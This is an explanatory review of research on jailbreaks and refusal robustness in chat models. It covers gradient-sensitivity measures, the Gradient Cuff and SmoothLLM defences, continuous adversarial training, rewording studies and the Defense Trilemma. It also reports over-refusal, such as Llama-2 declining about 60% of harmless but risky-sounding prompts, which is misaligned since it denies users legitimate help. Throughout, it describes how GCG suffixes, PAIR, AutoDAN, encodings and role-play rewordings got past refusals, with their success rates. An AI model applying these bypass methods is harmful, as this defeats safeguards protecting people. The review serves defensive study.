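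Strengthening safety fine-tuning with a higher learning rate separated safe and unsafe activations further and made mixed tasks much less successful under both DPO and unlearning. But it slightly raised the success rates of mixed text under DPO, from 93.5% to 97.2%, and of the unfamiliar task under unlearning, from 92.3% to 98.5%.

Even for mixed tasks, lower sensitivity may not be why the attack failed more often. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning explicitly penalise following unsafe instructions. This penalty could lower both the gradient norm and the success rate without one causing the other. The experiment that moved the weights past their trained values also counts against a simple causal link. Sensitivity on unsafe prompts kept falling as the weights moved further, but jailbreaks became less successful only for the model with supervised fine-tuning.

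A low gradient at the prompt is weak evidence that an attacker has to move far. In the two-number example, suppose a later layer prevents the null token's logit from rising above 8. The logit is flat at u = 1, so the gradient norm there falls from 10 to 0. This cap masks the gradient, but the model still stops refusing at the same place, where 10u drops below s. The distance to that place from s = 3 and u = 1 is about 0.70 with or without the cap. A certificate would need the null token's margin and an upper bound on its local Lipschitz constant, and Jain and colleagues report neither. The three jailbreaks also use different tokens from an ordinary unsafe prompt, so they may lie outside any small ball around one.

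The fourth attack is closer to what the gradient measures, because it makes small changes to vectors. Jain and colleagues say their table confirms the inference for such attacks too, but the table covers only the three jailbreaks.

Without an attack, the model with supervised fine-tuning scores 99.8% for null tokens on unsafe prompts, yet 51.6% for following their instructions. A token can't both be null and follow the instructions, so the two figures can't describe the same answers. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation supplied the correct earlier tokens and had the model predict only the next one. The 51.6% would then measure how often the model continues an unsafe answer that has already begun. If Jain and colleagues scored the attacks in the same way, the rates under attack would also mostly reflect later tokens, while the gradient norm concerns only the first.

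This distinction probably matters in larger models too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and has little effect on later ones. If a harmful answer has a long enough beginning, it is then likely to continue. A low gradient norm at the end of the prompt would not reveal this weakness.

### Evidence from larger models

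Jain and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which have more than 2,000 times as many parameters as their own models. They wrote about 50 short prompts that pair a task with an object, then used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. In the chat versions of both models, activations for safe prompts were separated from those for unsafe prompts. In Llama-2, the weight change from safety fine-tuning also pointed mostly in directions that the old weights could not produce.

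Jain and colleagues did not measure sensitivity in any of their Llama experiments, and they say in their conference talk that they verified only some of their claims on Llama. The comparison is also less clean than in the small model, because Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 from between instruction training and safety fine-tuning. They had to compare the chat model with the original pretrained one, so the differences they found include the effects of learning to follow instructions.

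Later work on larger models supports parts of the mechanism:

- *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in a range of chat models. Erasing or amplifying it changes whether a model complies with harmful prompts.
- *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the weight updates that teach safety lie in a few directions, while those for other skills spread over many.
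- *HARC* (2026) reports that the internal activations of aligned models can register a jailbreak prompt as not harmful, which matches the finding that jailbreaks resemble safe prompts.

If refusal depends on one direction, spreading it over several should make it harder to disable. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to use more refusal-related features. The model refused some prompts that every comparison model answered. These prompts came from PAIR, an automated attack that often hides a request in a fictional scenario. The result indirectly supports the account of the weight change and the activations, but it does not show how sensitivity changed.

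As of October 2026, no replication of the sensitivity result on a larger model is known. Two recent papers use similar tools for other purposes. *DANGERLENS* (2026) computes Jacobians for models before and after safety training, but averages them over 1,000 samples of generic text, so the averages can't show a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. *Antibody* (2026) compares gradient norms on harmful and harmless examples, but it takes the gradients with respect to the model's weights, so they measure how strongly training on an example would change the model, not how strongly changing the prompt would affect its output.

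The evidence for the sensitivity result comes from one 3-million-parameter model design, one artificial language and one form of refusal. Jain and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, although they list it among the common methods of safety fine-tuning. Repeating the measurement on an open chat model would take one forward and one backward pass per prompt. A comparable test would need safe and unsafe prompts of similar length, and a version of the same model trained to follow instructions but without safety fine-tuning.

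## Do other measurements on harmful prompts agree?

Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning makes a small model less sensitive on harmful prompts. One measurement on larger models appears to give the opposite result. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) found steeper gradients on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, and used the difference to build a jailbreak detector. Both findings can be correct, because the two groups took gradients of different outputs and used different kinds of harmful prompt.

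### How Gradient Cuff works

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses prompt x. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

which is the probability that the model does not refuse. To estimate it, they sample ten responses and count those that contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If seven of the ten do, the estimated loss is 0.3.

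A count of phrases has no gradient that software could compute with the chain rule. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from differences:

1. Draw a random vector u with one normally distributed number for each embedding coordinate.
2. Add 0.02 · u to the embedding of every token in the prompt.
3. Sample ten responses to the shifted prompt and estimate its refusal loss.
4. Divide the change in the loss by 0.02 and multiply u by the result.
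5. Do this for ten random vectors, combine the ten results and take the norm.

This takes 110 responses per prompt. The detector first rejects a prompt if the model refuses in more than half of the ten responses to the original version. It then rejects any remaining prompt whose estimated gradient norm exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues set the threshold on a separate collection of harmless prompts, so that the two steps together reject at most 5% of them.

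They tested the detector on Llama-2 7B Chat and on Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama-2. The malicious prompts were 100 harmful instructions, disguised with each of six jailbreak methods. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds an optimised string of characters to the request. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP write a new prompt in ordinary language, and the other two translate the request or encode it in Base64. The harmless prompts were 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chat models.

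| Model | Detector | Jailbreak prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | refusal rate only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2 | refusal rate and gradient norm | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | refusal rate only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | refusal rate and gradient norm | 74.3% | 3.4% |

All the figures include prompts that passed the detector but that the model then refused. On Vicuna, the gradient norm raised the share of rejected jailbreaks by 45 points and the share of rejected harmless prompts by less than 3, so it provides information that the refusal rate does not.

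Searching for phrases is a crude way to judge responses, since a useless answer without an apology counts as a successful attack. By this measure, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 77% of the time without the detector and 26% with it. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the rates were 46% and 13%. The detector also remained effective against most attacks adapted to it. The exception was PAIR on Vicuna, where the rejection rate fell from 69% to 36%.

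### What the estimated gradient measures

The estimate reflects how the refusal loss changes over a finite distance, rather than its slope at a single point. Embeddings in these models have 4,096 coordinates, so adding 0.02 · u moves each token by a distance of about 1.28. The refusal loss could be flat at the prompt itself and still change over that distance.

The estimated norm is largest when the model never refuses the original prompt and always refuses all ten randomly shifted versions. It should then be about 1,012, assuming the ten results are averaged. The printed formula sums them, but the reported norms fit an average. For GCG prompts on Llama-2, the median and the upper quartile were both 1,013.24. So for at least a quarter of these prompts, the model probably always answered the original and always refused every shifted version.

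Sampling error also increases the estimate. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time and the shifts don't change that rate. The counts from ten responses would still vary by chance, and the estimated norm would typically be about 180. That is above the threshold of 131 for Vicuna, though well below the 429 for Llama-2. A prompt that the model always answers or always refuses produces no such variation. On Vicuna, the second step can therefore flag a prompt because the model refuses it only some of the time, even if the slope isn't steep. This may well help to detect jailbreaks.

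Adding the same vector to every token also limits the estimate. If raising a coordinate in one token makes refusal more likely and raising it in another makes refusal less likely by the same amount, the effects cancel and the estimate misses both. If raising it changes the likelihood of refusal in the same direction for every token, the effects add up, and longer prompts get higher values.

### The same input can look flat or steep

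Even an exact gradient depends on which output we differentiate. Let z be the log odds of refusal, so the refusal probability is p = sigmoid(z). At z = 6, the model refuses 99.75% of the time. Someone who wants an answer might instead track −log(1 − p), the negative log probability of not being refused. The table gives the slopes of p and −log(1 − p) with respect to z.

| z | Refusal probability p | Slope of p | Slope of −log(1 − p) |
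|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |

The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse or nearly certain not to. Taking the logarithm divides that slope by 1 − p and leaves p, which is close to 1 when refusal is nearly certain. By the chain rule, the gradient norm with respect to the embeddings is the slope in the table times the gradient norm of z. At z = 6, the logarithmic measure therefore gives a sensitivity about 400 times as large as p does for the same model and input.

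The choice matters in practice because GCG minimises the negative log probability of a response that begins with a word such as "Sure", a loss similar to −log(1 − p). An attacker who uses this loss can have a strong gradient to follow at a prompt where the refusal probability is almost flat.

Neither slope alone gives the distance to the point where the model stops refusing. If z falls by 1 for each unit that the input moves, the model refuses half the time once the input has moved by 6. That distance is the same whether a researcher reports z or p. Over it, p falls by almost 0.5, but the slope of p at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.015.

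### Which differences does this explain?

| | Jain and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | largest logit for the first token of the response | probability that the response is not a refusal |
| Harmful prompts | plain requests | requests disguised by a jailbreak |
| Change to the input | infinitesimal, separate for each token | about 1.28 per token, the same for every token |
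| Models | 3 million parameters, artificial language | 7 billion parameters, ordinary text |
| Result | lower sensitivity on harmful prompts | higher sensitivity on jailbreak prompts |

Harmless prompts look so different in the two studies because the studies measure different outputs. A chat model almost never refuses an ordinary question, so the refusal probability p is near 0 and the refusal loss is flat. The largest logit on a harmless prompt depends on the text, so its gradient can be large even though p hardly changes.

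For harmful prompts, the choice of prompt matters at least as much. Gradient Cuff applies its gradient step only to prompts that the model answers in at least half of the first ten responses. Plain harmful requests, which a safety-trained model reliably refuses, would mostly be filtered out at the first step, and the refusal loss would also be nearly flat on them. At z = 6, for example, all ten responses would be refusals 98% of the time. Jain and colleagues also measured higher gradient norms on successful jailbreaks than on plain harmful prompts, so the two studies agree on jailbreaks.

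Something other than the sigmoid must have lowered the gradient norm on harmful prompts in the small model, because Jain and colleagues differentiated a logit, which does not flatten as the model becomes more confident. The sigmoid also does not explain the effects of model size, of artificial text, or of replacing an exact gradient with large random shifts. Computing both measures on one chat model, with plain and disguised versions of the same requests, would show how much each of these factors matters.

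### Are refusals stable under rewording?

Gradients measure sensitivity to changes in embeddings that no user could produce by typing. Rewording a prompt tests sensitivity on real text. The prompt-sensitivity indices described earlier do this for responses in general, and *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) does it for refusals. Heverin collected requests for malicious material that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had refused. He rewrote each request 25 times, such as by giving the model a role, making the request hypothetical or changing the level of detail. He then coded each response by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

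| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 66 | 65 |
| Responses to reworded prompts | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Originals with at least one rewording that got past the refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Rewordings that got past it: ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rewordings that got past it: keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Rewordings that got past it: malware code | 0% | 0% |

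The failures were concentrated in a minority of the prompts. If each of the 25 rewordings of a prompt had had the same independent 5.3% chance of breaking GPT-4.1's refusal, the refusal would have failed at least once for about three quarters of the original prompts. It did so for fewer than a third, with an average of about four failures each. A low average sensitivity on harmful prompts is compatible with this pattern but would hide the prompts where the refusal is fragile. Whether a refusal failed also depended more on what the user asked for than on the style of the rewording.

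Heverin describes the study as exploratory, and not all the rewordings are equivalent to the originals. Some ask only for a high-level or non-operational description, which a model might reasonably provide. A model can also answer a prompt it refused a moment earlier, so chance plays a part too. Running each unchanged prompt 25 times would show how many failures were due to the new wording.

### Harmless prompts near the boundary

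Rewording can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request. For example, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* that Llama-2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both declined a request for a humorous picture that pokes fun at a politician "while respecting their rights".

To see where such prompts lie, they projected the last-token activations from a model's final layer onto two dimensions. Harmless and harmful prompts formed separate groups, and harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse tended to lie near the boundary. If the refusal probability changes quickly across that boundary, small edits to these prompts should often change whether the model refuses. This would fit the higher sensitivity that Jain and colleagues found on safe prompts after safety fine-tuning. However, the projection doesn't show how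 steeply the output changes, and it leaves out most of the activation.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, looked directly for inconsistent refusals. They took 2,000 prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless, and expanded them to about 10,000 by generating rewordings. Two Llama-2 models refused about 60% of the set, while seven other models refused between 2% and 8%.

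For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored how much the accepted and refused prompts differed in their token embeddings, in the probabilities the model gave their tokens, and in how predictable the text was to the model overall. They call a refusal severely confused if its average score reaches 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. They conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties.

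The conclusion is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. The models' average scores all lie between 0.67 and 0.754, so a cutoff of 0.75 makes small differences between them look large. The score also rises as two prompts become less alike, although one would expect a contradiction to be more serious when the prompts are more alike.

The finding that refusals of low-risk rewordings are less consistent than refusals of risky ones is also doubtful, because the amount of shared wording seems to explain the difference better than the level of risk. Anonto and colleagues report severe confusion in 59% of low-risk cases and 28% of high-risk cases, but the low-risk rewordings also shared more words with the original prompts. Among rewordings that shared few words with the originals, the rates were 27.3% for low risk and 27.8% for high risk, though each of these groups contained fewer than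 20 refusals.

### Attack suffixes that a few changed characters disable

Sensitivity can also work against the attacker. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that small random changes can disable the suffixes that GCG adds to harmful requests. On Vicuna, the suffixes averaged 106 characters and made the model comply with 98% of the requests. On Llama-2, they averaged 95 characters and made it comply with 51%. After random changes to 10% of a suffix, or about ten characters, the success rate fell below 1%.

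It is not entirely clear which changes had this effect. The main text mentions inserting characters and replacing a continuous block of them, but the figure caption mentions replacing scattered characters instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that restates the result, follows the main text.

The defence, also called SmoothLLM, adapts randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each one, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, the defence returns one of those, and otherwise it returns one of the other responses. It changes characters anywhere in the prompt because it has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

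With more than six copies and scattered replacements, the success rate of GCG fell below 1% on both models. With two copies and changes to 10% of the characters, it was 3.1% on Llama-2 and 13.9% on Vicuna. The Vicuna figure is hard to reconcile with the test on suffixes alone, because the voting rule requires both copies to succeed, so a single altered copy must have succeeded at least 13.9% of the time. The choice of judge may explain this. Robey and colleagues note that when they changed many characters, the model often complained about "unrelated words and symbols", and that several judges count this reply as a jailbreak.

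Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the defence works. It assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. With ten altered copies, the defence works if at least five defeat the attack. If each copy has an 80% chance of containing k or more changes in the suffix, the defence works with probability 99.4%. However, real suffixes have no such exact cutoff. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) states that the assumption rarely holds in practice, and replaces it with a probability that the attack survives a given number of changes.

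These results agree with the large gradient estimates for GCG prompts in Gradient Cuff. In both cases, a random change to a successful attack usually restores the refusal. But random changes to a refused prompt would very rarely produce an answer, since GCG's default settings use about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. Image classifiers show the same contrast between random noise and adversarial changes. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, directions that move a model from refusing to answering can remain around harmful inputs.

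Jailbreaks in ordinary language are less fragile. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. When Hu and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna, using 110 copies of each prompt with 20% of the characters changed, the model refused 56% of GCG prompts, 25% of PAIR prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. They measured this by counting refusal phrases, which overstates the failures because a harmless reply to a garbled prompt counts as a successful attack. When GPT-4 judged the replies, SmoothLLM cut the average success rate of the six attacks on Vicuna from 46% to 24%, while Gradient Cuff cut it to 13%.

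Changing characters also lowers accuracy on ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama-2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss with a variant that answers the original prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak.

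## What can sensitivity show about a language model's safety, and what can it not?

Low local sensitivity shows that small changes to a prompt's embeddings barely change the measured output. It does not show that the output is safe, or that the model would respond the same way to a rewritten prompt. A safe model has to be sensitive in some places, because it must refuse some prompts and answer others that closely resemble them. Low sensitivity can still be useful, since training models to refuse under small embedding changes also makes many text jailbreaks less successful.

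### How far away is the next prompt?

The harmful request "give the design of bombs" and the harmless request "give the history of bombs" differ in one word. If "design" and "history" are single tokens, both prompts have the same number of coordinates, so we can measure the distance between them. If the two words' embeddings also have the model's average length and are at right angles, as random vectors with thousands of coordinates nearly are, the prompts are √2, or about 1.41, average embedding lengths apart.

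In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) train models to withstand changes to each token's embedding within a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 of this unit. A ball of radius 0.05 reaches only 1/28 of the way from "design" to "history", so a local Lipschitz constant on that ball does not cover even a one-word edit. Jailbreaks usually change far more than one word. GCG appends a long string, and PAIR rewrites the whole request.

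A ball around the harmful prompt with a radius above 1.41 is too large, because it also contains the harmless prompt, which the model should treat differently.

This argument limits what a measurement inside the ball can prove, but it does not show that the model behaves differently outside. The same weights process every prompt, so a model that learns to refuse throughout a small ball may also refuse rewritten requests far away from it, though experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

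### Training a model to refuse throughout a ball

Continuous adversarial training, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Take a harmful request with two possible answers, a harmful one and a refusal.
2. Shift the embedding of every token within its ball, using ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Update the weights so that, at the shifted embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
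4. Train on ordinary conversations too, so that the model stays useful.

If x stands for the request's embeddings and δ for the worst change found, the training minimises

−α · log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p(harmful answer | x + δ)] − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt),

where α sets the weight of safety against usefulness. The method tests whether the refusal survives and does not penalise the slope itself. It gives no certificate, because ten steps can miss a worse change.

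Its main attraction is speed. Finding one adversarial example takes ten forward and ten backward passes. An earlier method called R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, needs about 2,570 passes.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied the method with a radius of 0.05 to six chat models. They attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, five times each. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after training. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model prefers the chat model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

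| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Both attacks became less successful on every model, although the training included no jailbreaks written in text. A control experiment suggests that the embedding changes caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with a related method but left out the embedding changes, it did not become more robust.

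They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG. The evidence is limited, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all from variants of Gemma.

*MixAT* (2025) tested how far the protection extends. It compared methods of training Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, including a new method that places some of the balls around persuasive paraphrases of the harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

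| Attack | No defence | Balls around requests | Paraphrases without balls | Balls around requests and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Persuasive paraphrase | 87.5 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| At least one attack works | 100.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 15.0 |

Balls around the original requests gave much less protection against rewritten requests than against GCG. This fits the small-ball argument, but distance cannot fully explain the difference, because the long strings GCG adds also take the prompt far outside the ball. GCG leaves the original request in place, so the model may recognise it more easily. Neither paraphrases nor balls were enough on their own, but combining them reduced the share of requests with at least one successful attack to 15%.

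The results for PAIR vary between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it succeeded 10% of the time against the version of Zephyr they made with continuous training and 40% against the R2D2 version. *MixAT* reports the opposite, with success rates of 42.5% for continuous training and 7.5% for R2D2. PAIR uses a second language model to write its prompts, so differences in how the researchers ran it could explain the disagreement.

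### A constant answer is perfectly insensitive

A model that complies with every request in the same words is unsafe, yet its Lipschitz constant is 0, the best possible score for sensitivity. A model that always refuses in the same words gets the same score, although it is useless. Even when two models both give sensible answers, one may have a lower constant only because its logits are smaller.

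The training results above show a milder version of this problem. GCG's success rate against Mistral fell to 7.4%, but the model's win rate also fell, to 15.8%. Some of the apparent robustness may be lost ability, since a model that seldom gives good answers is also of little use to an attacker. Qwen2.5 lost less ability. Its win rate fell by 14 points, while GCG's success rate against it dropped from 71% to 21%.

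Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma between 0.00125 and 0.3. Larger radii generally made the model more robust and less useful, and the most robust models had no measurable usefulness. In the tests of *MixAT*, continuous training lowered Zephyr's score on "XST" from 98.8 to 50.8. This is probably XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding balls around paraphrases made the model both more robust and less restrictive, raising the score to 74.0.

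Fu and Wang offer a theory of why changes to embeddings protect against attacks on the input itself. Their model is a transformer with linear attention. It receives N examples of a linear rule, each with an input and an answer, and must predict the answer for a new input. During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. During testing, an attacker shifts the last M inputs by up to ρ each. They prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

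(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. For a fixed matrix, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, and they conclude that this explains the method's success.

A one-dimensional case suggests a less favourable reading. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 and there are many examples. If w is the embedding weight, the trained model's prediction is the correct answer multiplied by

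w² / (w² + ε²).

With w = 1, the model predicts the full answer for ε = 0, half for ε = 1 and a tenth for ε = 3. As ε grows, the prediction approaches 0 whatever the examples are. An attacker can then no longer change the prediction, but the model has stopped using its input. The constant in the bound allows for this kind of error. Training can also enlarge w, which offsets the effect of ε, so the theory does not show that real models become less useful as ε grows. But a falling bound does not show whether a model is usefully robust or no longer uses its input.

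The theory also does not cover the step from continuous inputs to discrete words, because its attacker shifts inputs continuously within a ball. In related work from 2025, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found that training against attack suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes that are quadratically longer.

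Fu and Wang used their bound to design a penalty that makes the embedding matrix's singular values more equal. On Vicuna, the win rate after training was 36.7% without the penalty and 65.1% with it, while GCG's success rate rose only slightly, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% without the penalty to 29.7% with it. The comparison does not isolate the penalty, because Fu and Wang also reduced the safety weight α from 0.5 to 0.1. Changing the penalty's own weight between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, so the lower α may account for much of the gain on Vicuna.

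### Safety requires sensitivity somewhere

If a score differs by D between two prompts a distance d apart, its average slope along the straight line between them is D/d. The slope is therefore at least D/d somewhere on that line, so the Lipschitz constant of any region containing the line is also at least D/d.

Suppose we want a model to refuse "give the design of bombs" 99% of the time and "give the history of bombs" 1% of the time. The log odds of refusal are 4.6 for the first prompt and −4.6 for the second, so D is 9.2. With d = 1.41, the constant is at least

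9.2 / 1.41 ≈ 6.5

per average embedding length. If training forced the constant down to 1, the log odds could differ by only 1.41. The best symmetrical compromise would be to refuse the harmful prompt 67% of the time and the harmless one 33% of the time.

This steep place doesn't have to be near either prompt. The score can be flat within a distance of 0.05 of each prompt and fall somewhere between them. A model can therefore behave safely with low local sensitivity at both prompts, but not with low sensitivity everywhere.

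The distance between the two prompts also limits their combined robustness. A ball in which the model always refuses cannot overlap one in which it always answers, so the two radii add up to at most 1.41. If refusals extend to a distance of 1.3 from the harmful prompt, at most 0.11 remains for the harmless one. The log odds must then fall from 0 at the boundary to −4.6 at the harmless prompt within that distance, an average slope of about 40. Small changes to the harmless prompt would lead to refusals. Jain and colleagues found higher gradient norms on harmless prompts after safety fine-tuning. A boundary close to those prompts would fit this finding, although they measured a different output.

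Sensitivity also has to be in the right direction. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but agreed to both when they began each request with "Could you please". The model had become sensitive to the grammar of its training examples rather than to harm. This mistake can't be detected from the gradient norm. If the first coordinate represents harm and the second politeness, the gradients (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same length, but only a model with the first gradient distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

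### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study programs that rewrite each prompt before a language model receives it. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x is. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if it is above. The program, which they call a wrapper, turns x into D(x). They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

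- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts stay as they are.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

In a connected space, there must be a prompt z with a score exactly at the threshold τ and safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave z unchanged, and z's score is not below the threshold.

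In its basic form, the theorem still allows a wrapper that fails only at the threshold. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Let the wrapper leave x unchanged up to 0.5 and replace it with 1 − x above that, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. This wrapper is continuous, leaves all safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only at 0.5, where the score equals the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of failure is harmless if responses at the threshold are benign.

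Lipschitz constants determine how far the effect spreads. If f has a constant L and the wrapper has a constant K, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · (distance from x to z).

Prompts close to z therefore have scores close to the threshold, though they can still be on the safe side. In the example, L and K are both 1, and the prompt 0.6 has a score of 0.4, the lowest possible under the inequality. Bhatt and colleagues use global constants, but the proof involves only the points z, x and D(x), so it is enough to use local constants on balls around z that contain these points.

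Another theorem gives conditions under which a whole region stays unsafe. Let G be the gradient norm of f at z, and let ℓ be the largest change in f between a prompt and its rewrite, per unit of distance between them. A prompt at a small distance t from z in the steepest direction has a score of about τ + Gt. The wrapper can move that prompt by at most (K + 1)t, so it lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)t. If G is greater than ℓ(K + 1), the prompt stays unsafe.

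This condition holds only for wrappers that move prompts in directions where the harm score changes slowly. For Llama-3 8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, for a hypothetical wrapper that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. These estimates are inconsistent because, near the steepest part of the boundary, that wrapper would move prompts in the direction where the harm score falls fastest, so ℓ would be at least 5 and the condition would fail.

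In their experiments, safety depended heavily on the wrapper. They placed prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirect the prompts were and how strongly they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe without a wrapper. With a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost exactly along lines of equal harm, 68 cells were unsafe, including the 3 for which the theorem guaranteed failure. Wrappers that could jump between cells left 29 unsafe with a reach of three cells, 3 with a reach of five, and none with a reach of eight.

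The assumption of continuity does not fit text well. Written prompts are separate points, so they do not form a connected space, and the theorem does not apply. A wrapper could replace every unsafe prompt with the same harmless one and leave the rest unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues respond that scores for a finite set of prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. The theorem then holds for the extended function, but the prompt z may lie between token embeddings, so no user could type it.

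Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must map at least two different prompts to the same prompt. This loses information, but a filter that replaces bomb requests is meant to do that, and Bhatt and colleagues say such a defence works this way.

The results do not cover safety fine-tuning, filters on the model's output or systems that reject prompts. Computer verification has confirmed that the results follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real systems.

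Low sensitivity stabilises a model's mistakes as well as its refusals. If the harm score has Lipschitz constant L and a jailbreak's score exceeds the safety threshold by 0.2, every input within a distance of 0.2/L of the jailbreak is unsafe too. Lowering L from 1 to 0.1 expands the radius of this unsafe ball from 0.2 to 2.

### A safety measure with an assumed constant

*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) defines safety by the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that an attack on the embeddings can cause between the new and the original next-token probabilities. The attacker can shift the embeddings only by a limited total amount and must keep a statistic of the attention weights within a set limit to avoid triggering a monitor. The divergence is 0 if the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it has no upper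 limit.

Let h be the combined output of the attention heads before the attack and h′ the output after it. Nguyen and Zhu prove that

KL divergence ≤ L² / (4κ²) · ‖h − h′‖²,

where κ is the temperature of the final softmax and L is the Lipschitz constant of the function that turns h into logits. They assume that L is finite but do not report a value for it. With κ = 1 and a shift of 0.1 in h, the bound is 0.0025 if L is 1, but 25 if L is 100. A divergence of 25 is enough to make a token certain whose original probability was one in 70 billion. Without a value for L, the formula gives no guarantee for any particular model.

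L may also be hard to bound. If h comes from an early layer, the function includes all the later layers, for which known bounds can be extremely large. In GPT-2, the logits also depend on vectors that bypass the attention heads, and the formula omits these vectors.

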